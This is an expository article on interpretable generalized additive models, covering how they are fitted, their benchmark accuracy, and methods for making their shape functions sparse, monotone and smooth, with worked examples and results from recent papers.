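# Constraining generalized additive models to be sparse, monotone and smooth

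## What a generalized additive model is and what the 2021 challenge asks for

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one from each input variable. Each contribution can follow a curve of any shape, so a GAM can represent a risk that stays flat until middle age and then climbs, which a straight-line model cannot. Each curve depends on only one variable, so a person can plot them all and see the whole model. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s as an extension of generalized linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression. GAMs have done especially well on large sets of medical records, where many variables are continuous.

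A GAM can be hard to read even though it can be plotted. One fitted to hospital records can have dozens of jagged curves, some of which contradict what doctors know. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists ten open technical problems in building models that people can understand. The third is how to keep GAMs simple and how to use them to find faults in data.

### The formula and its scale

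The standard form is

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value for a given set of inputs, and b0 is a constant. Each f is a shape function, the curve that gives one variable's contribution. The link function, g, puts the expected outcome on a scale where adding contributions makes sense. For a house price, g can leave the value unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, the expected value is a probability p, which must stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of curves can fall outside that range. The usual link is therefore the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which can take any value. To make a prediction, one adds the constant and the contributions to get a total s, then inverts the link: p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

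Suppose, as an invented example, that a GAM for the risk of death in hospital has b0 = −2.0 and three variables. For one patient, the age curve contributes +0.8, the blood pressure curve +0.5 and the temperature curve −0.3. The total is −1.0, so the probability is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If the patient's blood pressure changes so that its curve contributes +1.5, the total becomes 0 and the probability 50%. For a much healthier patient, with a total of −4.0, the same one-unit increase would raise the probability only from 1.8% to 4.7%. Heights on different curves can be compared with each other, but how much one unit changes the probability depends on the patient's total.

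The zero line on each plot is a convention. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) points out that adding a constant to one shape function and subtracting it from another leaves the predictions unchanged. The common remedy is to centre each curve so that it averages zero over the training data. A value of +0.8 for age then means 0.8 above the average contribution of age in that dataset.

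### A step function as a set of yes-or-no columns

In many GAMs the shape functions are step functions, flat except where they jump. Any step function is a weighted sum of threshold indicators, each of which equals 1 when the variable is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. The age curve in the invented model might be

f(age) = 0.3·[age > 50] + 0.5·[age > 65] + 0.6·[age > 80]

A 45-year-old gets 0, a 70-year-old gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and an 85-year-old gets 1.4. (The curve is not centred; centring it would only move a constant into b0.)

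So one can replace the age column with three yes-or-no columns and recover the curve by ordinary logistic regression. Doing the same for every variable and every possible threshold turns the GAM into a linear model on a very wide table. A laboratory measurement with 1,000 distinct values yields 999 columns, and neighbouring columns are nearly identical. For example, "age > 50" and "age > 51" differ only for people aged 51.

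In this form, sparsity, monotonicity and smoothness can all be described in terms of the weights. A variable drops out of the model when all its weights are zero, so feature sparsity means that few variables have nonzero weights. Each nonzero weight is one jump, so step sparsity means few nonzero weights in the whole table. If all of a curve's weights are zero or positive, the curve never falls, as Rudin and colleagues note, and is therefore monotone. A curve is smooth when each of its weights is small, which can conflict with sparsity. For example, a curve can climb by 1.0 in a single jump, which is sparser, or in fifty jumps of 0.02, which is smoother. If the weights are whole numbers and only a few are nonzero, the GAM is a scoring system, a points table that a doctor can add up at the bedside.

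### How the curves get fitted

The oldest method uses splines, smooth curves that join short polynomial pieces. A spline is also a weighted sum of fixed functions of the variable, so it too is linear in its columns, but the columns hold decimals instead of zeros and ones. The classic fitting procedure is backfitting, which holds all curves but one fixed, computes the residuals (the part of the outcome the other curves don't explain), and fits the remaining curve to them from scratch. It then moves to the next variable and keeps cycling until the curves stop changing.

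The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) replaces splines with small decision trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presents the open-source Python package of the same name, which includes the EBM. Training starts from flat curves. The algorithm fits a tiny tree to the current residuals using only the first variable, multiplies the tree's output by a very low learning rate, and adds the result to that variable's shape function. It then repeats this for each of the other variables in turn, and cycles through them all for thousands of rounds. Because each step is so small, the order of the variables hardly matters, and the algorithm splits an effect between two variables with overlapping information instead of assigning it all to whichever came first. To make the curves more stable, the EBM uses bagging, which runs the procedure on many resampled versions of the data and averages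 the resulting curves.

Pairwise terms come last. With 30 variables there are 435 possible pairs, too many for anyone to inspect. The usual method for selecting pairs, FAST, first fits the one-variable curves and then adds pairs one at a time according to how much each reduces the remaining error. Each pairwise term appears as a heatmap. After training, the trees for each variable collapse into one lookup table, so a prediction takes only lookups and additions.

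InterpretML's documentation lists the current defaults for its regression version as 16 outer bags, a learning rate of 0.04, up to 1,024 bins per variable and trees with at most two leaves. A two-leaf tree splits one variable at a single threshold, so each tree in effect adds one weighted indicator to the sum, and a finished curve can have hundreds of steps. By default, training also no longer rotates strictly through the variables, but mixes in greedy rounds that update the variable that most reduces the error. Setting the parameter greedy_ratio to 0 restores something close to the older behaviour.

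Standard EBMs get their error bars by refitting on resampled data, which is slow and has only a heuristic justification. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, changed the update so that the model is a moving average of trees instead of a sum. This let them prove that the fitted curves follow a normal distribution in large samples, and so derive confidence intervals for each curve.

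Neural additive models (NAMs), which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021, use a small neural network for each variable. Each network turns one input value into one number, and the model adds these numbers. Standard backpropagation trains all the networks together instead of cycling through the variables. The original design included a special unit for fitting jagged curves, but according to Zhang and colleagues, later work got better results with ordinary units.

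Of the two older methods, boosted trees have generally been more accurate. Rudin and colleagues cite a 2012 comparison by Yin Lou and others in which boosting with shallow, bagged, single-variable trees generally performed best.

### Accuracy beside unrestricted models

Rudin and colleagues hold that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data. The first published EBM results fitted that view. Nori and colleagues ran five datasets with default settings and measured the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On an income dataset of 32,561 people, the EBM and LightGBM, a boosted-tree program with no restriction on how it combines variables, both scored 0.928, while logistic regression scored 0.907.

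Five datasets are few, and the EBM's own developers ran the test. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, built a much larger benchmark, with 51 datasets that survived a manual screening of 1,053. They rank methods by Elo, the rating system from chess, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, printed the leaderboard as it stood at the end of October 2026, with 99 entries. A few rows place the EBM:

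| Method | Elo | Average gap to the best method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model, default) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (tuned and ensembled) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM (tuned and ensembled) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, default) | 1,209 | 20.8% |
| Random forest (default) | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model (tuned and ensembled) | 988 | 33.8% |

The last column shows how far the best method's error on each dataset is below the listed method's, as a percentage averaged over datasets. By the Elo formula, the tuned EBM should beat the tuned linear model on about 82% of datasets and lose to tuned LightGBM on about 71%. But its error is much closer to LightGBM's than to the linear model's. It performs about as well as untuned boosted trees. Foundation models, which barely existed in 2021, rank far above all of these. They are networks pretrained on huge numbers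 of mostly synthetic tables, and they predict on a new table without further training.

These figures slightly overstate the GAM's performance. The settings that Erickson and colleagues tried for the EBM, which its developers supplied, include pairwise terms, so the model tested is more than a sum of one-variable curves. The "ensembled" entry also blends the predictions of several EBMs, and nobody would read such a blend off one set of plots. A single tuned configuration scores 1,220. The search also imposed no sparsity or monotonicity, so the figures leave out the performance lost to those constraints.

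On fixed benchmark data, additive models predict less well on average than models without the additive restriction, and the gap is wider now than when Rudin and colleagues wrote. But their argument rests mainly on a different setting, in which an analyst reads the model, notices a problem with the data, fixes it and refits the model. TabArena holds the data fixed, so it cannot measure the gain from those repairs.

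Some questions about a GAM can be hard to compute even when its formula is readable. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) proved that finding the smallest set of input values that by itself guarantees a classification takes polynomial time for spline GAMs but is intractable, under standard assumptions, for EBMs and NAMs with continuous inputs. This difference disappears when each variable can take only a few listed values. They also showed that Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit among variables, are hard to compute exactly for every type of GAM classifier they studied.

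### The third challenge

Rudin and colleagues treat interpretability as a set of constraints that vary by field. In their general formulation, the analyst minimizes the average error plus C times a penalty for being hard to interpret, subject to any hard constraints. C sets how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model. For GAMs, the open question is which penalties and constraints to use and how to solve the resulting minimization problem.

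In Challenge 3.1, "How to control the simplicity and interpretability for GAMs", simplicity comes from having few shape functions and keeping each one smooth. Monotonicity also helps when prior knowledge justifies it, for instance that risk increases with age. Many earlier methods used convex penalties to encourage sparsity and smoothness, because these have no false minima where an algorithm can get stuck. A typical method added a roughness penalty to keep the curves smooth and a lasso-type (L1) penalty to remove variables.

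Rudin and colleagues see three drawbacks in this approach. The L1 penalty distorts very sparse models because it shrinks the weights it keeps. Smoothing can reduce accuracy, as Lou and colleagues found in 2012. It can also erase a real jump, such as one in mortality around retirement age. To preserve that jump, Rudin and colleagues suggest combining a smooth, increasing function of age with a single indicator at retirement, and they note that analysts were still making such choices by hand.

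Boosting avoids the convex penalties, but AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm, adds a new term to the model at every round, and nothing in the procedure limits the number of terms or smooths the curves.

In Challenge 3.2, Rudin and colleagues ask "How to use GAMs to troubleshoot complex datasets?" Medical records omit important facts and contain misleading ones, such as billing codes. A GAM fitted to these records may show a pattern that contradicts medical knowledge. The best-known example is a lower observed risk for patients with asthma. Rudin and colleagues ask whether a GAM could help identify the missing factor behind such a pattern, such as retirement or special treatment, and whether it could help reconcile records that hospitals keep in several storage systems.

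The 2021 paper illustrates both parts of the challenge with a medical researcher who wants to use raw records to predict which pneumonia patients will die. Some measurements are missing, and not at random, and the insurance codes do not convey exactly what happened to a patient. She decides that the records still hold enough signal and fits a GAM with boosted trees, partly because she can then plot continuous variables such as age. If she can't control sparsity, she may get more curves than she can analyse. Controlling sparsity, smoothness and monotonicity might give her a model that predicts well and also shows her which variables are missing or wrongly recorded. She could then develop an even simpler model for the clinic, such as a decision tree or a scoring system.

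## Making the model sparse

A GAM can be sparse because it uses few variables (feature sparsity) or because its shape functions have few steps (step sparsity), and neither guarantees the other. An EBM restricted to five variables has five plots to read, but each plot can have hundreds of steps. A model with 20 steps in total fits on a card, but those steps may belong to 20 different variables, all of which someone has to measure. Feature sparsity matters most when variables are expensive to collect, as laboratory tests are, or when there are more plots than anyone will read. Step sparsity matters most when people apply the model by hand or want to check each threshold.

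In the table of threshold indicators, the two goals differ only in what the penalty counts:

- for steps, minimize error + λ × (number of nonzero weights)
- for variables, minimize error + λ × (number of variables with at least one nonzero weight)

Here λ is the penalty for each additional step or variable. Both are L0 penalties, which are the same for a small nonzero weight as for a large one. The search is difficult because there are more than 10^47 ways to choose 20 columns out of 2,000, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

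### What an L1 penalty does to a sparse model

The L1 penalty, or lasso, avoids that search by penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero weights. This makes the problem convex and fast to solve, but it gives a different solution from penalizing the number of nonzero weights.

In a model with three columns that do not overlap, the best weight for each column is the same whether or not the others are included. Suppose the separate estimates are 3.0, 1.0 and 0.8, and the analyst wants to keep two columns. An L1 penalty applies soft-thresholding, which moves every estimate towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. Removing the third column requires a threshold of 0.8, which shrinks the other two weights to 2.2 and 0.2. An L0 penalty removes a column only if including it reduces the error by less than the penalty per column. In this example, the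 reduction is half the square of the column's estimate. With a penalty of 0.4 per column, the third column is removed because it reduces the error by only 0.32. The second column reduces the error by 0.5, so it stays, and the remaining weights are still 3.0 and 1.0.

On the log-odds scale, a weight of 1.0 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a weight of 0.2 multiplies them by 1.2. Anyone reading the L1 model would conclude that the second variable hardly matters. An analyst who tunes the L1 penalty for prediction will often choose a lower penalty to reduce this shrinkage, which lets unneeded columns back in. The distortion is mild in a model with many terms and severe in a model with few.

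Threshold indicators are numerous and also highly correlated, which adds to the problem. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026) warn in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* that the lasso and other shortcuts can give poor solutions when columns are numerous or highly correlated.

Two well-known methods apply the convex approach to smooth curves. Sparse additive models (SpAM), which Pradeep Ravikumar and colleagues developed in the late 2000s, penalize the overall size of each variable's curve. Because the penalty applies to all of a variable's spline weights as a group, it can set the whole curve to zero at once. GAMSEL, by Alexandra Chouldechova and Trevor Hastie (2015), also lets a variable enter as a straight line, so each variable ends up absent, linear or curved. Group penalties also shrink the curves they keep. If the three numbers above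 were the sizes of three curves, the second curve would be reduced to a fifth of its proper height.

*Meta Additive Model* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps SpAM's group penalty and adds a small neural network that learns how much weight to give each training case, so that outliers and wrong labels distort the fit less. The network needs a small set of clean cases to learn from.

### How FastSparse searches

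FastSparse keeps the L0 penalty and searches by trial replacement. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models*, designed it for yes-or-no outcomes and for tables with thousands of nearly identical columns. It minimizes the logistic loss plus a fixed charge per nonzero weight, usually with a very small ridge penalty (a charge on squared weights). Starting from a rough solution, it repeats these steps:

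1. It drops one column from the model, beginning with the one that has the fewest failed replacements so far. A column that has survived many attempts is probably important, so it waits at the back of the queue.
2. It ranks the columns outside the model by how steeply the loss would fall if they came in, and takes the steepest as the first candidate.
3. It looks for two trial weights on either side of the candidate's best weight. The usual step formula never passes the best weight, as Liu and colleagues proved, so FastSparse doubles or triples the step to overshoot. It then tries the midpoint.
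4. From the loss and its slope at these trial weights, it computes a lower bound on the loss that any weight on this candidate could reach.
5. If the bound is no better than the current model's loss, it discards the candidate and tries the next. Otherwise it finds the candidate's best weight and accepts the swap if the loss really falls, then readjusts all the weights.

The bound in step 4 saves most of the computation, because it lets the algorithm reject a candidate without finding its best weight. With a ridge coefficient of λ2, the loss curves upwards at least as fast as a known parabola, so it can fall by at most α²/(4λ2) from a point where its slope is α. Suppose λ2 is 0.001 and a trial weight gives a loss of 520 with a slope of 0.2. The loss can fall by at most 0.04/0.004 = 10, so no weight can bring it below 510. If the current model has a loss of 505, the algorithm rejects the candidate.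 Two trial weights on opposite sides of the minimum give a tighter bound, which is why the algorithm overshoots. Liu and colleagues call these bounds quadratic cuts.

A second version of FastSparse replaces the logistic loss with the exponential loss, the one that AdaBoost minimizes. It needs columns coded as −1 and +1, and for these the best weight has a formula, so there is no search along the line at all. Each case counts in proportion to its current loss. A column's weighted error, d, is the share of that total on cases where the column and the outcome have opposite signs. With total loss H and a price of λ0 per column, a new column stays out if d lies within

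1/2 ± √(λ0(2H − λ0)) / (2H)

and otherwise enters with weight ½ ln((1 − d)/d).

At H = 100 and a penalty of 1 per column, columns with errors between about 0.43 and 0.57 are excluded. A column with an error of 0.45 would reduce the loss by only 0.5, less than the penalty. One with an error of 0.40 reduces it by 2.0 and enters with weight 0.5 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.20. A column with an error of 0.60 reduces the loss by the same amount and enters with weight −0.20. The plots show log-odds, which are twice the score under the exponential loss. Since a column changes by 2 when it switches from −1 to +1, a weight of 0.20 appears as a jump of about 0.8 in log-odds.

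### What the experiments found

The best-known result uses credit data that the scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition in explainable machine learning. Splitting the variables at every observed value gave 1,917 columns for about 10,000 cases. FastSparse kept 19 of those columns and took under five seconds. Its AUC was close to 0.8, about as high as the best black-box models had reached.

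FastSparse was generally two to five times as fast as earlier methods. The main comparison was with L0Learn, an earlier program that also swaps columns under an L0 penalty, and the two found models of practically equal quality. The lasso's models were worse. On two sets of criminal-recidivism data they were less accurate for the same number of columns, and on artificial data with highly correlated columns the lasso failed to recover the columns that had generated the outcome.

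FastSparse stops when no single swap improves the model. A better model that differs in two columns at once may still exist, and the algorithm does not determine whether one does or how much better it would be.

For some problems, exact solvers can now prove which sparse model is best. They use branch and bound, which repeatedly splits a set of possible models in two by forcing one column in or out, and computes for each new set a loss that no model in it can beat. If that bound is higher than the loss of the best model found so far, the solver discards the set. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, made the bounds much faster to compute, and Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, process thousands of sets at once on a graphics processor. Their solver proved which model was best on every problem they reported.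 On a drug-discovery dataset with 89,989 columns, of which the model could use at most 45, the proof took 37 minutes.

The hardest problem was a small one, with 500 cases and 500 highly correlated columns. It took 72 minutes and 3.8 million branches, while a problem with 16,000 of each took under two minutes. With few cases, many different models probably fit almost equally well, and the solver has to rule them out one by one. (It can also list them, which gives the Rashomon set, all models within a stated margin of the best.)

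There are two reservations about using the method for GAMs. Its main tests did not use threshold indicators, where neighbouring columns are even more alike. It also needs a ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights that are kept but does not decide which ones go to zero. For now, it is practical to run FastSparse, and to use its answer as the starting point for an exact solver if the application justifies the longer run time.

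### Paying per variable instead of per step

FastSparse does not directly control the number of variables, but a newer L0 method, *FAST* (Liu and Mazumder, 2024), does. (It is unrelated to the pair-selection procedure of the same name in EBMs.) FAST adds a fixed penalty for each variable and an L1 penalty on the size of the jumps within each curve. It fits one variable's whole step function at a time and keeps it only if the improvement exceeds the fixed penalty. It then tries swapping variables in and out, much as FastSparse does with columns.

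Liu and Mazumder compared the methods on 20 regression datasets with limits of two to ten variables. FastSparse's test error was on average 132% higher than FAST's with two variables and 48% higher with ten. FastSparse also had a higher test error than an ordinary linear lasso at every limit.

That result is less damaging to FastSparse than it looks. The test limited the number of variables, which FAST controls directly, but not the number of steps. A model penalized for every step will approximate a steady slope with two or three steps, and even a straight line can fit better than that. The test also used numerical outcomes, while Liu, Zhong and colleagues developed FastSparse for classification. FastSparse might well have won a comparison with a budget of 20 steps, but Liu and Mazumder did not run one. FAST selects variables without shrinkage, but its L1 term still shrinks the jumps in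 the curves that remain, contrary to what its description suggests.

### Thinning out an EBM

Standard EBM training visits every variable in turn, so even useless variables get a curve. A table with 300 columns produces at least 300 plots.

Ranking the variables by their average contribution, keeping the top few and refitting works badly when variables overlap, because the EBM divides a shared effect among them. Five versions of the same measurement may each rank low, and the analyst may then discard all five. When Liu and Mazumder added three, six and then nine correlated columns to a housing dataset, the error of this method rose markedly, while FAST's did not. They also lowered the price of every home by $20,000 in districts with a median income above $40,000. Both methods' plots showed the drop clearly at first. After ten correlated columns were added, the drop was hard to see in the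 EBM's flattened curves but still clear in FAST's.

In *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble (2023) instead prune the fitted model with a lasso. They replace each value in the table with the contribution the EBM assigns to it, so each column holds the heights of one curve. They then fit a lasso to these columns, allowing no negative weights because those would turn curves upside down. Finally, they multiply each curve by its weight and remove those with a weight of zero. InterpretML has had functions for the last two steps since version 0.4.4.

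The paper's main example predicts how fast the disease ALS progresses in 1,822 patients, from 369 variables. The full EBM had 379 terms (one curve for each variable and ten pairwise terms) and a mean squared error of 0.265. The lasso cut it to 19 terms with little change in error.

The 19 remaining terms are less readable than their number suggests, because a reader must read nine curves and ten heatmaps, which together involve 20 variables. The lasso kept all ten pairwise terms, each combining the time since onset with another variable, but removed the curve for time since onset alone. Four of the nine curves contribute so little that they could probably be removed too. A lasso tuned for prediction often leaves such weak terms, because a penalty strong enough to remove them would also shrink the useful ones.

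In a second example, predicting who buys caravan insurance, the model went from 96 terms to 13, counting the constant. The AUC fell from 0.755 to 0.728, a larger loss than in the ALS case. In both examples the authors chose the penalty strength on the test data, which they acknowledge is leakage. The results for the small models are therefore somewhat optimistic. Setting aside a third portion of the data for that choice would avoid the problem. Refitting an EBM on the remaining terms would also undo the shrinkage.

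### Sparse neural additive models

Removing a variable from a NAM means removing its whole network. A group penalty is again the natural choice, this time on the weights leaving each input. But the group lasso is not differentiable at zero, and ordinary gradient descent tends to oscillate around zero without settling there. The weights become small but never exactly zero, so the analyst has to pick a cut-off afterwards.

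Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, avoid the penalty's corner at zero by splitting each group of weights into D factors, the original weights and D − 1 extra multipliers called gates. They then put an ordinary squared penalty, which is smooth, on every factor. For a group of size s, this penalty is smallest when all D factors are equally large, and it then equals s^(2/D). With D = 2 this is s, the group lasso. With D = 4 it is the square root of s, so a curve four times as large has only twice the penalty. Large curves therefore shrink less than under the group lasso and small ones disappear sooner, which is closer to L0. Kolb and colleagues proved that the smooth problem has the same local minima as the original problem, which penalizes each group by s^(2/D) directly.

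The test used 1,000 artificial cases with 20 variables, five of which affected the outcome. The NAM with a plain group lasso did not reach zero on its own. With D = 3 or 4, the best models were much sparser than with D = 2 and had a clearly lower error than the plain group lasso. However, the 20 variables were independent of one another, which is rare in real data.

*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of curves in advance. Each network's input starts as a weighted mixture of all the variables, and training gradually narrows it to a single variable. The table gives test accuracy for a full NAM, this method with 500 and 50 curves, and a NAM on 50 variables chosen beforehand by a standard relevance score.

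| Dataset (variables) | All variables | 500 curves, chosen in training | 50 curves, chosen in training | 50 variables, chosen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (561) | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| ISOLET (617) | 95.3% | 95.8% | 92.6% | 74.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (784) | 86.3% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 56.7% |
| Epsilon (2,000) | 89.5% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 80.1% |
| guillermo (4,296) | 77.1% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 76.8% |
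| Gisette (5,000) | 97.2% | 96.8% | 94.4% | 90.5% |

Choosing variables during training is more accurate than choosing them beforehand on five of the six datasets, often by a wide margin. The relevance score used to choose beforehand rates each variable alone, so it probably selects many that carry the same information, such as neighbouring pixels in Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothes. But the models that match the full NAM have 500 curves, too many for anyone to read. With 50 curves, accuracy falls by one to five points. Kishimoto and colleagues say their method has little advantage below 100 variables, a range that includes many medical and financial tables.

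### Choosing a method and an amount

FastSparse is the natural choice for a yes-or-no outcome and a model that people will check line by line. FAST suits a numerical outcome when the aim is to use few variables but give each a detailed curve. If an EBM is already in use and has hundreds of terms, lasso reweighting is quick and preserves the shapes of the curves it keeps. Sparse NAMs make sense mainly for people who need a neural network anyway, for instance to train the model together with an image network. In that case, D = 3 or 4 is a better default than a group lasso.

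None of these methods determines how sparse the model should be. A common rule, which Kolb and colleagues use in one of their experiments, is to take the sparsest model whose validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. With little data, the standard error is large, so the rule can remove real effects.

A model with too many terms is fairly easy to spot. Several variables that measure the same thing have similar, flattened curves. Some curves stay close to zero, and small jumps move or disappear when the analyst refits the model on a different sample. Removing terms hardly changes the validation error, as in the ALS example.

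When a model is too sparse, the error rises on the training data as well as on new data, but the plots can still look clean and easy to trust. For example, a risk that climbs steadily with age can become a single jump at 65, which gives patients of 64 and 66 very different scores. A variable that stays in the model can also take over the effect of one that dropped out, so its curve partly describes the missing variable. Steps that matter only to a small group are among the first removed, because each step is penalized the same however many people it affects.

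## Making the curves monotone and smooth

A sparse model can still have implausible curves. In a loan model, the predicted risk of default might fall between two and three late payments and rise again at four, perhaps because only a handful of applicants had three. A monotonicity constraint rules out such dips by requiring the curve to only rise or only fall.

A monotonicity constraint is reasonable when people know the direction of an effect before they look at the data. A driver with a worse claims record should not pay a lower premium, and a borrower with more debt should not look safer. Regulation can be another reason to use the constraint. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, points out that European data-protection law and banking rules require lenders to justify certain automated credit decisions to customers and supervisors. Such decisions are hard to justify if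 missing a payment improves an applicant's score. Koklev advises against constraining variables such as age, whose effect on credit risk is often U-shaped.

With threshold indicators, the fitting procedure can make a curve monotone by allowing only positive weights for a rising curve or only negative weights for a falling one.

### During fitting or afterwards

The alternative is to fit the curve freely and correct it later. This is usually done with isotonic regression, which finds the monotone curve closest to the original, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Suppose four bins have scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, with 100, 100, 300 and 100 cases. The second and third scores are in the wrong order, so the procedure replaces both with their weighted average, (100 × 0.4 + 300 × 0.2)/400 = 0.25. The corrected scores are 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.6. If the average had been below 0.1, the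 procedure would have included the first bin in it as well.

InterpretML supports both approaches for EBMs. The setting monotone_constraints restricts the curves during training, and the function monotonize applies isotonic regression to one finished curve. The developers recommend monotonize because boosting can compensate for a constraint on one variable during training by changing the curve of a correlated one. For example, if the curve for age isn't allowed to fall after 85, the curve for years since retirement can fall instead. The age plot then looks right, so the analyst doesn't learn that the data contradicted the assumption.

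Correcting a curve after fitting leaves the other curves as they were, even though they were fitted alongside the uncorrected version. It also leaves pairwise terms unchanged. If the corrected age curve rises by 0.1 between 60 and 70, but the heatmap for age and blood pressure falls by 0.3 for patients with low blood pressure, their total still falls by 0.2. InterpretML's developers therefore advise excluding every pairwise term that involves a variable whose total effect must be monotone. By default, `monotonize` infers the direction from the data, so an analyst who knows the direction should set it.

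Isotonic regression can also fit an additive model from scratch, without tuning, if backfitting applies it to each curve in turn. *Statistical Inference for Additive Monotone Models under the Fixed Lattice Design* (Ren, 2026) derives confidence intervals for such curves. The margin of error at a point shrinks with the square root of the number of cases on the flat stretch around it, so a stretch with 400 cases has half the margin of one with 100. The proof covers numerical outcomes and data that form a complete grid, with one case for every combination of values. Hospital records do not form such a grid.

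Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, build the monotone constraint into a NAM. Some earlier monotone NAMs penalized falling stretches instead, but training balances such a penalty against the error, so a small dip can remain. For each variable with a known direction, Laub, Pho and Wong replace the neural network with a lattice, a row of heights at grid points joined by straight lines. Each height must be at least as large as the one before. After every training step, the algorithm moves any heights that break this rule to the nearest values that satisfy it. A pairwise term gets a two-dimensional grid, which must rise along the constrained variable at every value of the other. If a variable's own curve and all its pairwise terms rise, their sum rises too.

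Laub and colleagues tested the model on 163,212 Belgian motor policies. They required claim frequency to rise with the bonus-malus score, which goes up as a driver's record worsens. The model predicted slightly better than an EBM, a boosted-tree model and an unrestricted neural network. They did not compare it with the same NAM without the constraint, so the constraint's effect on accuracy is unknown. None of the five pairwise terms in the final model involved the bonus-malus score, so they tested the two-dimensional version of the constraint only on synthetic data.

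A lattice does not prevent the problem that InterpretML's developers warn about, because its curves are also trained together. An analyst who is still looking for faults in the data should fit the curves without constraints and make them monotone afterwards. Building the constraint into training is safer for a finished model that has pairwise terms and is required by a rule to be monotone.

### What monotonicity costs in accuracy

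Koklev compared boosted-tree models with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Both versions used the same data splits, variables and tuning options. The table shows the relative loss in performance from the constraints, averaged over the three libraries. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

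| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained variables | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

Performance barely fell on the two largest datasets. On the Polish data, the ranking of companies became only slightly worse, but the predicted probabilities became much worse. This matters to a bank that uses those probabilities to set prices or reserves.

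Koklev also tested XGBoost with every constraint reversed. The average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit it reached 21.2%. On the Polish data, however, reversing the constraints made the loss only 1.6 times as large. Koklev attributes this to the structure of the variables. Alternatively, some of the 41 original directions may have been wrong, and Koklev suggests rechecking constraints that reduce AUC nearly as much as reversed ones do.

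These models are not GAMs. In a boosted-tree model that combines variables freely, a constraint on one variable has to hold at every combination of the others, while a GAM without pairwise terms only needs that variable's curve corrected. A GAM may well lose less from the constraint, but this benchmark did not measure that.

### Smoothing, and jumps that should stay

A monotone curve can still be a jagged staircase. The classic remedy is a roughness penalty, which makes bends in the curve costly. If f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on are the heights at evenly spaced points, a common version adds this to the error:

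λ × Σ (f(k+1) − 2f(k) + f(k−1))²

The expression in brackets is zero when three neighbouring points lie on a straight line, so even a steep line adds no penalty. A jump of 1.0 between two flat stretches has two sharp bends and adds a penalty of 2λ. If the same rise takes ten steps of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.02λ. The penalty therefore strongly favours ramps over jumps.

A fused-lasso penalty applies to the differences between neighbours instead:

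λ × Σ |f(k+1) − f(k)|

For threshold indicators, this is an L1 penalty on the weights, like the one in Liu and Mazumder's FAST. A rise of 1.0 adds λ to the penalty whether it comes in one jump or in ten steps, so the fitted curve can keep a real jump. The resulting curves tend to have flat stretches with a few jumps between them. The penalty still causes the usual L1 shrinkage. On a monotone curve, the sum of the absolute weights equals the distance from the lowest point to the highest, so the penalty compresses the whole curve.

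EBMs start with heavily regularized smoothing rounds that set the basic shape of each curve, though later rounds can still add jumps. The default is 500 smoothing rounds for single variables and 100 for pairwise terms. InterpretML has run these rounds by default since February 2024, so refitting an older model on the same data can produce different curves.

The main objection to smoothing is that some jumps are real, such as the one in mortality around retirement age that Rudin and colleagues describe. If the log-odds of death jump by 0.4 at 65 and a smoothed curve spreads this rise evenly between 60 and 70, the curve is about 0.2 too high for people just under 65 and 0.2 too low for people just over. Rudin and colleagues suggest a smooth rising curve plus one indicator at retirement, which works if the penalty applies only to the curve. But the analyst has to suspect the jump and know where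 it is. The analyst can look for it by first fitting the model with little smoothing.

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, found a similar jump in an EBM that predicts whether soil will move sideways in an earthquake. The score for distance to the nearest river peaked at 1.61 at about 100 metres, then dropped sharply to 0.5. A smooth S-shaped curve fitted this badly, so they used a step function. They also had a physical reason for the step. An open river bank gives the ground room to move, but only within a certain distance.

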